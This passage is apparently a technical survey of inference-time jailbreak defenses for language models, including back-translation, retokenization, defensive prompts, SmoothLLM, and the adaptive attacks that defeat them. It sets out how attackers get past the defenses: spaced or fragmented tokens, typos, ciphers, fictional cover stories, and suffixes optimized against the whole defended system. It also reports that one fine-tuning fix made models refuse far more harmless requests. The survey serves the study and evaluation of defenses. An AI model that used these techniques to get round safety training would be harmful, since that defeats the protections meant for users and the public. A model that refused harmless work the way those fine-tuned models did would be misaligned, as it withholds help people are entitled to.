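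The back-translation defense of Wang and colleagues doesn't translate anything between languages. It guesses the question from the answer, in four steps:

1. The protected model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the system returns a standard refusal.
2. Another model reads only the answer and guesses what request led to it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several.
3. The protected model receives the guessed request as a new prompt.
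4. If the model refuses the guessed request, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise the user gets the first answer unchanged.

In the heist example, the guess was a blunt request to steal from a valuable target, and GPT-3.5 refused it. The guess left out the fictional role because the guessing model never saw the prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that keeping the prompt from the guessing model makes the defense harder to attack, since the user writes the prompt but can only influence the answer.

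A bad guess could make the system refuse a harmless user. The system therefore checks whether the guessed request S′ fits the answer, by calculating the average log-probability of the answer's first N tokens:

l = (1/N) × Σ log p(oᵢ | S′, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

Here oᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. If l is below a threshold, the system ignores the guess and returns the original answer. The threshold in the main experiments was −2, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1 in 7. The defense lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench grade from 6.80 to 6.11 without this check and to 6.34 with it. It stopped 94% of PAIR's attacks in both cases.

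Back-translation did better than paraphrasing on nearly all the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried. On Vicuna, AutoDAN succeeded in 96% of cases without a defense, 70% with paraphrasing and 4% with back-translation. For persuasive prompts on GPT-3.5, the corresponding rates were 92%, 62% and 30%. Back-translation also stopped more than 90% of attacks that used fixed persona prompts collected from the internet. One of these prompts had worked better with paraphrasing than without any defense.

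Back-translation did worse when PAIR attacked the whole system, with the ASR rising from 6% to 44% on Vicuna, from 12% to 24% on GPT-3.5 and from 2% to 6% on Llama-2. The increase was even larger for paraphrasing on all three models, so back-translation's lead over paraphrasing grew. Back-translation can only refuse requests that the protected model would refuse if asked plainly, and Vicuna refuses the fewest of the three because its developers did little safety training.

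Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might hide the harmful content from the guessing model, for instance by requesting the answer in a cipher. They did not test white-box attacks on the full system. These attacks need a probability for the target answer, which is hard to define when the defense has several steps.

The extra calls also take time. Vicuna took 42 seconds on average to answer an MT-Bench prompt without the defense and 87 seconds with it. Generating only the first 20 tokens of the reply to the guessed request, which is usually enough to recognize a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds.

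### Splitting words into unusual tokens

Retokenization keeps the user's words but splits them into different tokens. Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and joins neighboring pieces according to a learned list of merges. BPE-dropout skips a random share p of the merges, so a word like "studying" that might normally be a single token might instead become "study" + "ing". At p = 0 the text gets its normal tokens, and at p = 1 it is split into characters and bytes.

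Jain and colleagues suspected that attack suffixes depend on particular combinations of tokens, which random splitting would disrupt. They expected ordinary text to suffer little, because training data contains many misspellings and oddly divided words. They tried dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and averaged four runs, since the splits are random. A rate of 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco. Falcon, the third model, has a different vocabulary.

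One adaptive attack against BPE-dropout uses a string of single characters separated by spaces. BPE-dropout cannot split a single character, so the string should reach the model unchanged.

| Model | Dropout rate | No attack | GCG suffix | Spaced characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0 | 6% | 79% | 7% |
| Vicuna | 0.4 | 11% | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 0 | 31% | 95% | 77% |
| Guanaco | 0.4 | 33% | 52% | 50% |
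| Falcon | 0 | 78% | 70% | 87% |
| Falcon | 0.4 | 73% | 78% | 81% |

Dropout reduced the ASR of the GCG suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco, but about half of the attacks still worked. Paraphrasing was much more effective against the same kind of suffix. Dropout did not lower the ASR on Falcon because Falcon answered most harmful requests even without an attack.

The spaced-character attack did no better than the original suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco, and only three points better on Falcon. These results are weak evidence for the defense because Jain and colleagues optimized the attack without dropout. On Vicuna, the attack was no stronger than the plain request even with the defense off, so its failure there doesn't show whether dropout works. An attacker who optimized a suffix over many random splits might do considerably better.

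The defense also lowered answer quality. With dropout at 0.4, the AlpacaEval win rate (the share of tasks on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer) fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. The split text also uses more tokens, so less text fits into the model's context.

### When unusual tokens weaken refusals

Dropout can disrupt a model's refusals as well as an attack. In the table's no-attack column, Vicuna answered 11% of plain harmful requests with dropout, up from 6% without it. On Guanaco, the ASR was about the same with and without the suffix at higher dropout rates. Jain and colleagues inferred that safety training had taught these models to refuse properly tokenized requests, and that this training did not fully carry over to requests whose tokens had been broken up.

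Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, tested this explanation on five families of open models. An algorithm inserted spaces into harmful requests wherever they most reduced the model's tendency to begin with a refusal. It reversed that tendency in 80% to 100% of the requests each model would otherwise have refused, and 48% of the reversed cases produced harmful answers. Breaking up safety-related words did more damage than breaking up neutral ones. Li and colleagues then searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts.

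Random dropout does not choose the worst places to split, so it should weaken refusals less than this algorithm did. But attackers can exploit the same gap. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) jailbroke Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 by changing how harmful requests were tokenized, without changing their text. *Do Anything Now* (2023) studied jailbreak prompts collected from online communities. Adding typos to 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their ASR on one version of GPT-3.5 from 48% to 86%, and typos were more effective than either round-trip translation or paraphrasing by a language model.

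Users of commercial models cannot choose the tokens directly, but they can retokenize a prompt by adding spaces to the text. Jiang and colleagues found that this left ArtPrompt's average ASR at 52%, but the rate fell from 78% to 54% on GPT-3.5 and rose from 32% to 56% on GPT-4. They suggest that the extra spaces acted as a new font for the drawings.

Combining paraphrasing and retokenization may help. In *h4rm3l* (2024), a study of automatically composed jailbreaks, paraphrasing followed by retokenization gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on almost all prompts, while some attacks still had a high ASR against retokenization alone. Unclear answers became more common under these defenses, especially on open models, so some of the apparent protection may have occurred because models could no longer interpret the request.

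Jain and colleagues proposed fixing the weakness by fine-tuning with BPE-dropout, so that models would learn to refuse retokenized requests. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that this kind of fine-tuning made a small Llama model more accurate on unusual tokenizations of two language tasks. This suggests that BPE-dropout helps models understand retokenized text, but the experiments did not measure refusals.

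Li and colleagues did measure them, but with visible changes such as spaces and misspellings instead of BPE-dropout. They made these changes to half of the harmful training prompts and trained the models to refuse them. The attacks largely stopped working on three of the five model families, but those models also refused harmless requests 19 to 61 percentage points more often.

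## Safety reminders and optimized defensive prompts

Paraphrasing and retokenization change the user's text. Developers can also leave that text alone and add some of their own, so that a model reading both is more likely to refuse a harmful request. Four published defenses do only this:

| Defense | Text added | Origin of the text | Attacks used in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminders | An instruction to produce only safe content | Handwritten | Jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGPT |
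| In-context defense (ICD) | One or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal | Requests from AdvBench, with refusals from a model | None |
| Prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) | 15 tokens before the user's text | Optimized | A GCG-style suffix |
| Robust prompt optimization (RPO) | 20 tokens after the user's text | Optimized | GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks |

### Reminders in plain English

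Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, studied jailbreak prompts for ChatGPT and proposed a defense that puts a reminder to behave safely in the system message, the part of the prompt that the developer writes and the user normally cannot edit.

Two later papers, which share three researchers, compared self-reminders with their own defenses and got very different results. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that a reminder lowered PAIR's ASR on Llama-2-7B only from 26% to 25%. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported a drop from 60% to 4% for the same attack and model. On Vicuna-7B, the second paper reported identical rates with and without the reminder for all five attacks tested,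 which is odd because almost any added text changes a few answers. The effect of a reminder seems to depend heavily on the model and test details, and neither paper explains the difference.

### Examples of refusals

Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Wei and colleagues used it both to attack and to defend models. Their attack fills the prompt with harmful requests that an assistant appears to have answered. Their defense, In-Context Defense (ICD), instead shows the model one or two harmful requests that an assistant refused, followed by the user's request.

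They explain both with a simple model of how a language model answers. They assume that its answers come from a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Examples in the prompt shift the mixture. To bring the expected harmfulness of an answer within ε of the purely safe or purely harmful level, it is enough to have this many examples:

refusals ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

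harmful answers ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Δ measures how clearly a single answer belongs to one distribution or the other. Safety training makes λ small, so the defender needs fewer examples. With λ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, four refusals or eight harmful answers are enough.

Each formula covers a prompt with only one kind of example, but a real attacker adds harmful examples to a prompt that already holds the refusals. Under the same assumptions, a refusal and a harmful answer of equal strength cancel out. An attacker who faces two refusals therefore needs about two extra harmful answers, which cost him almost nothing. Wei and colleagues tested this contest on Vicuna-7B:

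| Refusals added by the developer | ASR with 1 harmful example | ASR with 5 | ASR with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

The refusals nearly stopped an attacker who used one example, but not an attacker who used ten. Wei and colleagues suggest that a developer could also place refusals after the existing conversation.

ICD with two example refusals cut the ASR of suffixes optimized on other models from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama-2, but only from 35% to 21% on Qwen. PAIR still succeeded against ICD 48% of the time on Vicuna, down from 59% without the defense.

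Wei and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which GCG optimized its suffix with the refusals already in the prompt. The defense lowered the ASR from 95% to 75% on Vicuna, from 38% to 20% on Llama-2, and from 63% to 24% on Qwen. The attacker in this test also had the target model's parameters, so knowledge of the defense alone does not explain the jump from 4% to 75% on Vicuna.

### One context for both sides

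All four defenses assume that the model will give the developer's text more weight than the attacker's. Nothing in the system enforces this. Before a chat model answers, software joins the system message, any examples and the user's text into one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts. The model then computes the probability of each next token from the whole sequence:

p(answer | developer's text, user's text)

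A defensive prompt and an attacker's text both influence the model's output probabilities. An operating system checks a user's permissions in a separate step, regardless of what the user types, but a language model has no such step. Training can teach the model to favor the system message, but other text in the sequence can outweigh that tendency.

Nasr and colleagues describe an early case from the GPT-3.5 era in which developers added a short line to the system prompt to switch browsing off, and attackers soon learned to write a line that switched it back on.

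The attacker also has the advantage of moving second, because the developer must choose a defensive prompt before deployment and the attacker can then search for a jailbreak that works against it. PAT and RPO are designed to offset this advantage by generating attacks during optimization.

### Prompt adversarial tuning

PAT uses GCG's search method for both sides. The researchers keep a 20-token attack suffix and a 15-token defensive prefix, and update them in turn. They choose the suffix to minimize GCG's usual loss with the prefix in place, and the prefix to minimize

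α × [−log p(good answer | prefix + harmless question)] + (1 − α) × [−log p(refusal | prefix + harmful request + suffix)]

The first term in the prefix's loss is meant to preserve utility. A smaller α gives a stronger defense but a less useful model. Mo and colleagues used 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing search questions, and ran 100 rounds.

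The finished prefix lowered the average ASR of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. The five included AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, which were not used in the tuning. A prefix optimized on two Vicuna models also lowered PAIR's ASR on GPT-4 from 34% to 2%.

These tests assumed that the attacker did not know about the defense. Mo and colleagues regard white-box robustness as an ideal rather than a practical goal, but they did run one test in which the attacker had both the model's parameters and the defense. The results on Vicuna-7B were:

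| Attack | No defense | PAT, original test | PAT, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

Mo and colleagues concluded that PAT brings "reliable robustness". The prefix helped in this test, but AutoDAN still succeeded on more than a third of requests, seven times as often as in the original test. The adaptive attacks Mo and colleagues used were far from the strongest possible. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* tested self-reminders, ICD and PAT with a white-box attack, and each defense resisted it on at most 2% of requests.

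### Robust prompt optimization

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, noted that PAT optimizes against GCG alone and may not transfer well to other attacks. RPO uses three. The researchers optimized its suffix on Llama-2-7B with 25 AdvBench requests, as follows:

1. They add the current defensive suffix to each request.
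2. Every 50 steps, they generate new GCG and PAIR attacks with the suffix in place, and also try a set of handwritten jailbreaks. They keep whichever attack makes an agreeing opening most likely.
3. At every step, they try replacement tokens in the suffix and keep the one that makes a refusal most likely under that attack.

After 500 steps they fix the suffix and use it on other models too.

Zhou and colleagues also derive bounds on how much RPO helps. They explain that a suffix optimized against a strong attacker will work against a weaker one, and that protection may shrink if the new attacker is stronger. However, their formula for an unknown attacker adds the probability that this attacker is stronger, when by their explanation it should subtract it. As printed, the formula guarantees more protection against stronger attackers, so the support for RPO has to come from the experiments.

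They tested RPO on two benchmarks. The JailbreakBench column shows PAIR, the attack that was generally strongest there, and the HarmBench column shows the average of six attacks:

| Model | JailbreakBench, PAIR | HarmBench, six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 48.0% → 29.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 9.7% → 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 27.2% → 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

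The paper's summary gives only the JailbreakBench results for GPT-4 and Llama-2. RPO cut GCG's success rate to 0% on every model in that benchmark, but handwritten jailbreaks still succeeded on Vicuna 70% of the time, down from 79%, even though RPO was developed using them.

The gains on HarmBench were much smaller. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attacks and types of requests that the optimization had not covered. Unfamiliar attacks can't be the whole explanation, because PAIR was one of the three development attacks and its ASR on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%.

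In their own adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues let GCG and PAIR optimize against the suffix. On Vicuna, GCG's ASR rose from 0% to 1% and PAIR's from 16% to 20%, while on Llama-2 the ASR stayed at 0% for both attacks. They reported that 500 steps of GCG generally could not break the suffix, and suggested that jailbreaking might be easier to solve than adversarial attacks on image models.

### The re-test of RPO

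In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO on HarmBench and reached an ASR of 98% with a reinforcement-learning attack and 96% with a gradient attack. The highest average ASR on HarmBench in the original RPO paper was 29.6%, on Vicuna.

The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write jailbreaks. The attacking model, which had no safety training, proposes a prompt, receives the defended system's answer and a score, and tries again. Each session has five rounds, and Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions per request, or 160 prompts. The score combines the probability that the target model assigns to the harmful text with the output of HarmBench's own classifier. Between sessions, training adjusts the attacking model toward prompts that scored well. The attacking model also received the methodology section of the RPO paper. The researchers checked the successful attacks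 by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring.

The gradient attack was GCG, which had reached only 1% in Zhou and colleagues' adaptive test. The two results are not directly comparable because the benchmarks differ and Nasr and colleagues do not name the model they attacked. Still, the gap is too wide for GCG's earlier failure to be good evidence that RPO is robust.

One prompt that beat RPO presented the harmful request as research for a spy thriller, a kind of cover story people had used against chatbots for years. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without the defense, both for RPO and for two defenses against prompt injection, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. If RPO had blocked some types of attack, the successful attacks should have shifted toward others. This observation does not settle whether an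 attacker needs more tries when RPO is present, which would matter on a service that bans users after repeated attempts.

### Uses of a defensive prompt

Nasr and colleagues accept that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks. Many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot use such attacks, copied from the internet. Mo and colleagues tested five simple techniques that predate the automated attacks, including a persona prompt, an instruction not to refuse and an encoding of the request. On GPT-3.5, these succeeded 10% to 32% of the time without a defense, 1% to 13% with a self-reminder, and 0% to 4% with PAT.

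These defenses take little compute, since the developer does not have to retrain the model. ICD added at most 2% to the running time in Wei and colleagues' measurements. Optimizing an RPO suffix takes a few hours, and the developer can do it once on an open model and reuse the result.

The loss of utility is usually small but hard to predict. RPO lowered the MT-Bench grade from 9.32 to 9.20 on GPT-4 and from 6.57 to 5.96 on Vicuna-13B, and hardly changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. PAT lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench grade from 9.32 to 8.77 and slightly raised Vicuna-7B's. Measurements of ICD conflict. Wei and colleagues found that two refusals raised GPT-4's grade from 8.89 to 9.24, while Mo and colleagues found that ICD lowered it from 9.32 to 6.67. In Mo and colleagues' test, a self-reminder, which adds only one instruction, lowered it to 6.28. A developer would do well to measure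 the effect on the tasks the product handles.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models using RPO sometimes mention the defensive suffix in their answers, mainly when the user's instruction is short. They suggest adding the suffix only to longer prompts, since stronger attacks tend to be longer. But LatentBreak, the synonym attack, barely lengthens a request, so an attacker could use it on a short request to avoid the defense.

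## Attacking the whole defended pipeline when gradients are unavailable

GCG uses derivatives to guess which token changes will lower the attacker's loss. It can do so because a language model is a chain of smooth calculations, and the derivative of the whole chain is the product of the derivatives of its links. Suppose a defense g processes the prompt x before the model reads it. The attacker then needs

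dL/dx = dL/dg × dg/dx

where L is the loss. The first factor describes how the loss responds to the text that the model receives, and the second how that text responds to the attacker's prompt. Many inference-time defenses leave the second factor zero or undefined.

If a perplexity filter has a threshold of 5, an attacker who lowers a prompt's average from 5.8 to 5.2 sees no progress, because the filter refuses both versions in the same way. A paraphraser picks one word at a time, often at random, and because words are discrete, its output can't change gradually. Retokenization moves the boundaries between tokens, so the token that the attacker adjusted may no longer exist when the prompt reaches the model.

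If an attacker runs GCG unchanged on such a system, the loss may stop falling, and a researcher can mistake this for robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified this mistake in tests of image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They call missing or wrong derivatives "shattered gradients" and derivatives that vary with a defense's random choices "stochastic gradients". Attackers have four general ways around these obstacles.

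### A separate loss for each module

The attacker can write a loss for every part of the system and minimize a weighted sum:

loss = w₀ × (loss for the agreeing opening) + w₁ × (loss for the filter) + w₂ × (loss for the output check) + …

When a module's decision depends on a smooth score, an attacker can optimize against that score. A perplexity filter's yes-or-no decision has no useful derivative, but perplexity does. Jain and colleagues added perplexity to the attack loss, but their optimizer could not lower perplexity and the original loss at the same time.

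The weights cause some of the difficulty, because lowering perplexity keeps reducing the weighted sum even after the prompt passes the filter. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the weight on perplexity is 0.1. One candidate suffix has a jailbreak loss of 1.0 and a perplexity loss of 4.9, for a total of 1.49. Another has a jailbreak loss of 1.2 and a perplexity loss of 2.0, for a total of 1.40. Both pass the filter and the first is the better jailbreak, but the optimizer picks the second because its total is lower.

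### A differentiable stand-in

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defense but replaces its derivative with that of a smooth function that behaves similarly. Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass turns the input into an output and a loss, and the backward pass works from the loss back to the input, multiplying derivatives along the way. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense on the forward pass and used the smooth function only on the backward pass.

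The simplest case is a defense whose output stays close to its input. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1, can then serve as the stand-in:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

A defense might round every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before passing the image to a classifier. Both 0.31 and 0.32 become 0.3, so the true derivative is zero. With BPDA, the attacker computes which direction would help the attack if the pixel were 0.3 and moves the original pixel that way. If brightening helps, several small steps take the pixel past 0.35, and the classifier receives 0.4. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists this kind of rounding and JPEG compression among the defenses that attackers can circumvent with BPDA.

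Because each step is only approximately right, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack. It uses the stand-in only on the backward pass, because an attacker who also used it on the forward pass would be optimizing against an imitation of the defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

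BPDA works better on some text defenses than others. A filter's score can replace its decision, but the identity function is a poor approximation of a paraphraser. If the paraphraser drops a 20-token suffix, nothing in its output corresponds to those tokens, so a gradient computed on the paraphrase provides no information about how to change them.

### Averaging over the defense's randomness

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) for physical objects. An image that fools a classifier often stops doing so when the camera angle or the lighting changes. They therefore optimized the average result over many such changes:

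maximize E[log P(target class | t(x′))] − λ × E[distance between t(x′) and t(x)]

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one, t is a random change such as a rotation, E is the average over all the changes considered, and λ sets the penalty for visible alteration. The attacker estimates the averages by drawing new random changes at every step. The researchers tested 1,000 images under 1,000 random changes each, and the classifier chose the attacker's target class 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labeled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

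An attacker facing a randomized defense knows how the system draws its random changes but not which ones it will draw, so a suffix optimized against a single draw may work only on that draw. Against BPE-dropout, the attacker would score each candidate suffix on several random tokenizations and keep the one with the best average score.

Averaging over ten random splits per candidate would raise GCG's 256,000 candidate evaluations to 2.56 million. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that surviving a wider range of changes generally requires altering the image more. For text, this suggests that a suffix may have to be longer to survive heavy random editing, which would give the optimizer more tokens to search.

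### Scoring the final output

An attacker who can measure the loss of the whole system does not need derivatives. He can change a token, run the real system, and keep the change if the loss falls. In symbols, he solves

minimize L(F(x_adv)), subject to D(x, x_adv) ≤ d

where F is the complete defended system, L is GCG's usual loss for an agreeing opening, and D ≤ d limits how far the attack prompt x_adv may depart from the request x, for example to 20 added tokens. There are no weights to choose and no stand-ins to design. If a filter blocks the prompt, the system does not produce the agreeing opening, so the attacker penalizes perplexity without having to write a term for it.

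Each run of the system gives the attacker less information than a gradient would, so the attack needs many runs. The search can also get stuck if the filter blocks every candidate, because they all receive the same refusal and the attacker can't tell which is better. The attacker therefore needs a starting point from which at least some changes pass the filter. Attacks that use reinforcement learning or have a language model write the candidates also score the final output, but they search over whole prompts.

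### The I²-GCG attack

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, by Huanran Chen and colleagues, introduces I²-GCG, an attack that treats the model and its defense as one function. It modifies I-GCG, an earlier refinement of GCG. Chen and colleagues aimed to remove flaws in testing that make defenses look stronger than they are, and they do not claim to have invented a new optimizer.

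At each step, the attack tries 512 versions of a 20-token suffix, each with one token changed. It measures the loss of each version through the whole system and continues from the best one. The attack has four other features besides this end-to-end scoring:

- It makes sure that the tokens it optimizes are exactly the tokens the model later receives.
- It draws replacement tokens at random from the vocabulary instead of using gradients to shortlist them.
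- It starts each new request from the suffix it found for the previous one, which is called a warm start.
- It can run for up to 500 steps.

To measure what each feature contributes, Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B behind a perplexity filter, using 50 AdvBench requests. They took a 100-step version of the attack as a reference and removed one feature at a time. They ran every version three times, each with a different random seed:

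| Version of the attack | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 100 steps | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Optimized on the model without the filter | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |
| Token boundaries not matched | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Gradients used to shortlist tokens | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| No warm start | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |
| Full attack, up to 500 steps | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

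### How each omission can mislead a tester

The second row shows the result of attacking the bare model and adding the filter afterwards. Because the optimization doesn't penalize improbable text, the filter blocks most of the resulting suffixes. A team that ran only this test would have reported 92% robustness for a filter that the reference attack bypassed on 88% of requests. Chen and colleagues did not find that the exact form of an adaptive attack matters much. In their view, an attacker can write a loss for each module or score the whole system at once, as long as the attack includes every part of the real defense and doesn't replace any of it with an approximation such as BPDA.

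The mismatch of token boundaries is a flaw in the test, unrelated to the filter. GCG optimizes a sequence of tokens, but an attacker normally sends text, which the system tokenizes again. The new tokens can differ from the optimized ones, and one extra space between the request and the suffix is enough to cause this. The model then never receives the sequence that the attacker optimized, so the suffix has a much higher loss in use than during optimization. The effect is similar to that of a retokenization defense. With this flaw, ASR fell to 9.3%, about as low as when the attacker ignored the filter. A researcher who saw only that number could not tell whether the defense was strong or the test was flawed.

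Restoring gradients cut the ASR by about half, even though it gave the attacker more information. Chen and colleagues argue that gradients are unreliable when part of a defense is not differentiable, and cite earlier evidence that they contribute little to GCG anyway. Athalye and colleagues, working on image classifiers, treated gradient-free attacks beating gradient-based ones as a warning sign, because this often means the defense is obscuring the gradients.

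This row also has the widest spread, with an ASR of 82% on the second seed and 4% on the third. Chen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 36.7 to 53.3 percentage points for the loss caused by using gradients. They calculated it by resampling requests, so it probably understates how much the result could change with another three seeds.

Without the warm start, every request began from the same fixed suffix, and 100 steps were often too few. A short test from a poor starting point can therefore make a defense look robust because the attack ran out of steps. But the warm start also changes what the ASR measures. By the time the reference attack reached the last of the 50 requests, it had already tried about 2.5 million candidates on the other 49, so the 88% ASR describes an attacker who has practiced on the same system. For an attacker who wants one answer and has not practiced,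 36% is the better estimate at this budget, although they could practice on other requests first.

Going from 100 to 500 steps raised the number of successes from 132 to 149 out of 150. Some of the gain may have come from a different stopping rule, because the longer attack checked complete answers to decide when to stop, while the reference always ran for 100 steps. Checking the complete answer helps because GCG's loss rewards only an agreeing opening, and a model can agree at first and then refuse.

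The reference attack took about 11 minutes per request on one GPU. It tried 51,200 candidates per request, about a tenth of the 513,000 model evaluations that Jain and colleagues allowed their attackers, although the warm start makes the comparison rough. Chen and colleagues overturned the earlier favorable results for this kind of filter mostly by scoring candidates against the real system and keeping the tokens consistent.

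They used Alon and Kamfonas's whole-prompt filter, so the result does not show how well the attack would do against a sliding window.

### Four defenses on three models

Chen and colleagues then ran I²-GCG on perplexity filtering, ICD, self-reminders and PAT. They report robustness, the share of 50 AdvBench requests that the system still refused. In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from suffixes optimized on the undefended model, and the second from suffixes optimized on the complete system:

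| Defense | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 98% → 0% | 70% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| ICD | 96% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Self-reminder | 86% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| PAT | 86% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 100% → 0% |

Both tests use the same attack algorithm, models and judge, so the difference comes from whether the attacker could optimize against the defense. The single 2% result is one request out of 50.

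Only the perplexity filter blocks gradients. ICD, self-reminders and PAT add fixed text to the prompt, and an attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through any other text. Obfuscated gradients therefore cannot explain why GCG did much worse in Mo and colleagues' adaptive test of PAT and in most of Wei and colleagues' adaptive tests of ICD. Smaller search budgets, mismatched tokens or cold starts may have weakened those attacks, but Chen and colleagues ran their ablation only on the perplexity filter, so it is unknown how much each factor matters for the other three defenses.

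The study did not cover paraphrasing. In principle, an attacker could score each candidate through the paraphraser too, but at one second per paraphrase, the 51,200 candidates for one request would take 14 hours, or about three days if the attacker averaged over five random paraphrases of each. PAIR's results showed that attacks written in plain language can get past paraphrasing with less computation.

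### How far the results reach

The judge in these experiments counted an answer as a successful attack if it contained none of ten fixed refusal phrases. Rambling or useless answers therefore count as successes, and so do refusals in unusual words. Chen and colleagues state that the judge measures whether the model refuses and does not establish that the answer is harmful. Li and colleagues found with fragmented tokens that the difference between the two can be large. The 99.3% is therefore an upper estimate of how often the attacker got a usable answer. The judge's errors matter less when comparing versions of the attack, because the same rule was used for all of them.

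I²-GCG also needs unusual access. It does not use gradients, so the attacker does not strictly need the model's parameters, but he does need exact control over the tokens and the probability that the defended system assigns to an opening of his choice. A commercial service that returns only text provides neither. Chen and colleagues stress that their results do not make the defenses useless in practice, since most attackers know less. The first figures in the table partly support this, since each defense stopped most suffixes from an attacker who had access to the model but not the defense. Those figures do not cover attackers who query the defended system and rewrite their prompts in ordinary language.

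All three models are open and have seven or eight billion parameters, and the newest dates from 2024. With 50 requests, a measured robustness of 0% is consistent with a true robustness of up to about 6%. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the defenses, models and prompts they tested. They do not extend it to defenses that randomly perturb the prompt, because I²-GCG did not converge reliably on those even after 1,000 steps.

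## SmoothLLM and the randomized smoothing of prompts

SmoothLLM is the best-known defense that randomly perturbs the prompt. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed it in *SMOOTHLLM* as a wrapper that works with any language model, including one that the defender can only query. Like retokenization, it relies on attack strings being fragile, but it sends the model several altered prompts instead of one and takes a vote.

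### Copies, edits and a vote

For every prompt, the system goes through these steps:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt, for example ten.
2. In each copy, it edits q% of the characters at random, drawing new characters from an alphabet of 100.
3. The model answers every edited copy.
4. A judge marks each answer as jailbroken or not.
5. The system takes a vote. The attack wins if more than half of the answers are jailbroken, so a tie counts as safe.
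6. The system picks one answer at random from those that agree with the vote, and returns it to the user.

Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of edit. A swap replaces characters at random positions, an insertion adds a new character after each chosen position, and a patch replaces a run of consecutive characters. In a prompt of 168 characters, swapping 5% changes eight of them.

The user gets an answer to an edited copy of the prompt rather than the original. If the judge marks most of the answers as harmful, the system returns one of them instead of refusing. A developer with a reliable judge could withhold every answer it marks as harmful, but SmoothLLM uses the judge's labels only for the vote.

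The design came from an experiment in which Robey and colleagues randomly edited between 5% and 20% of the characters in each of a set of GCG suffixes. Without edits, the suffixes jailbroke Vicuna-13B 98% of the time and Llama-2-7B 51% of the time. Nearly every level of editing cut the ASR by at least half, and editing 10% of the characters brought it below 1% for some kinds of edit.

A single edited copy is not a dependable defense, because the edits may miss the characters that matter. The system also has no way to detect where a suffix begins, or whether there is one, so it has to edit the whole prompt, and some of the edits fall on the request. The vote makes up for the copies in which the edits did little damage to the suffix.

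### Results against four attacks

The table shows the ASR on requests from JailbreakBench, with ten copies and 5% of the characters edited:

| Attack | Model | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG | Llama-2 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG | GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| PAIR | Llama-2 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
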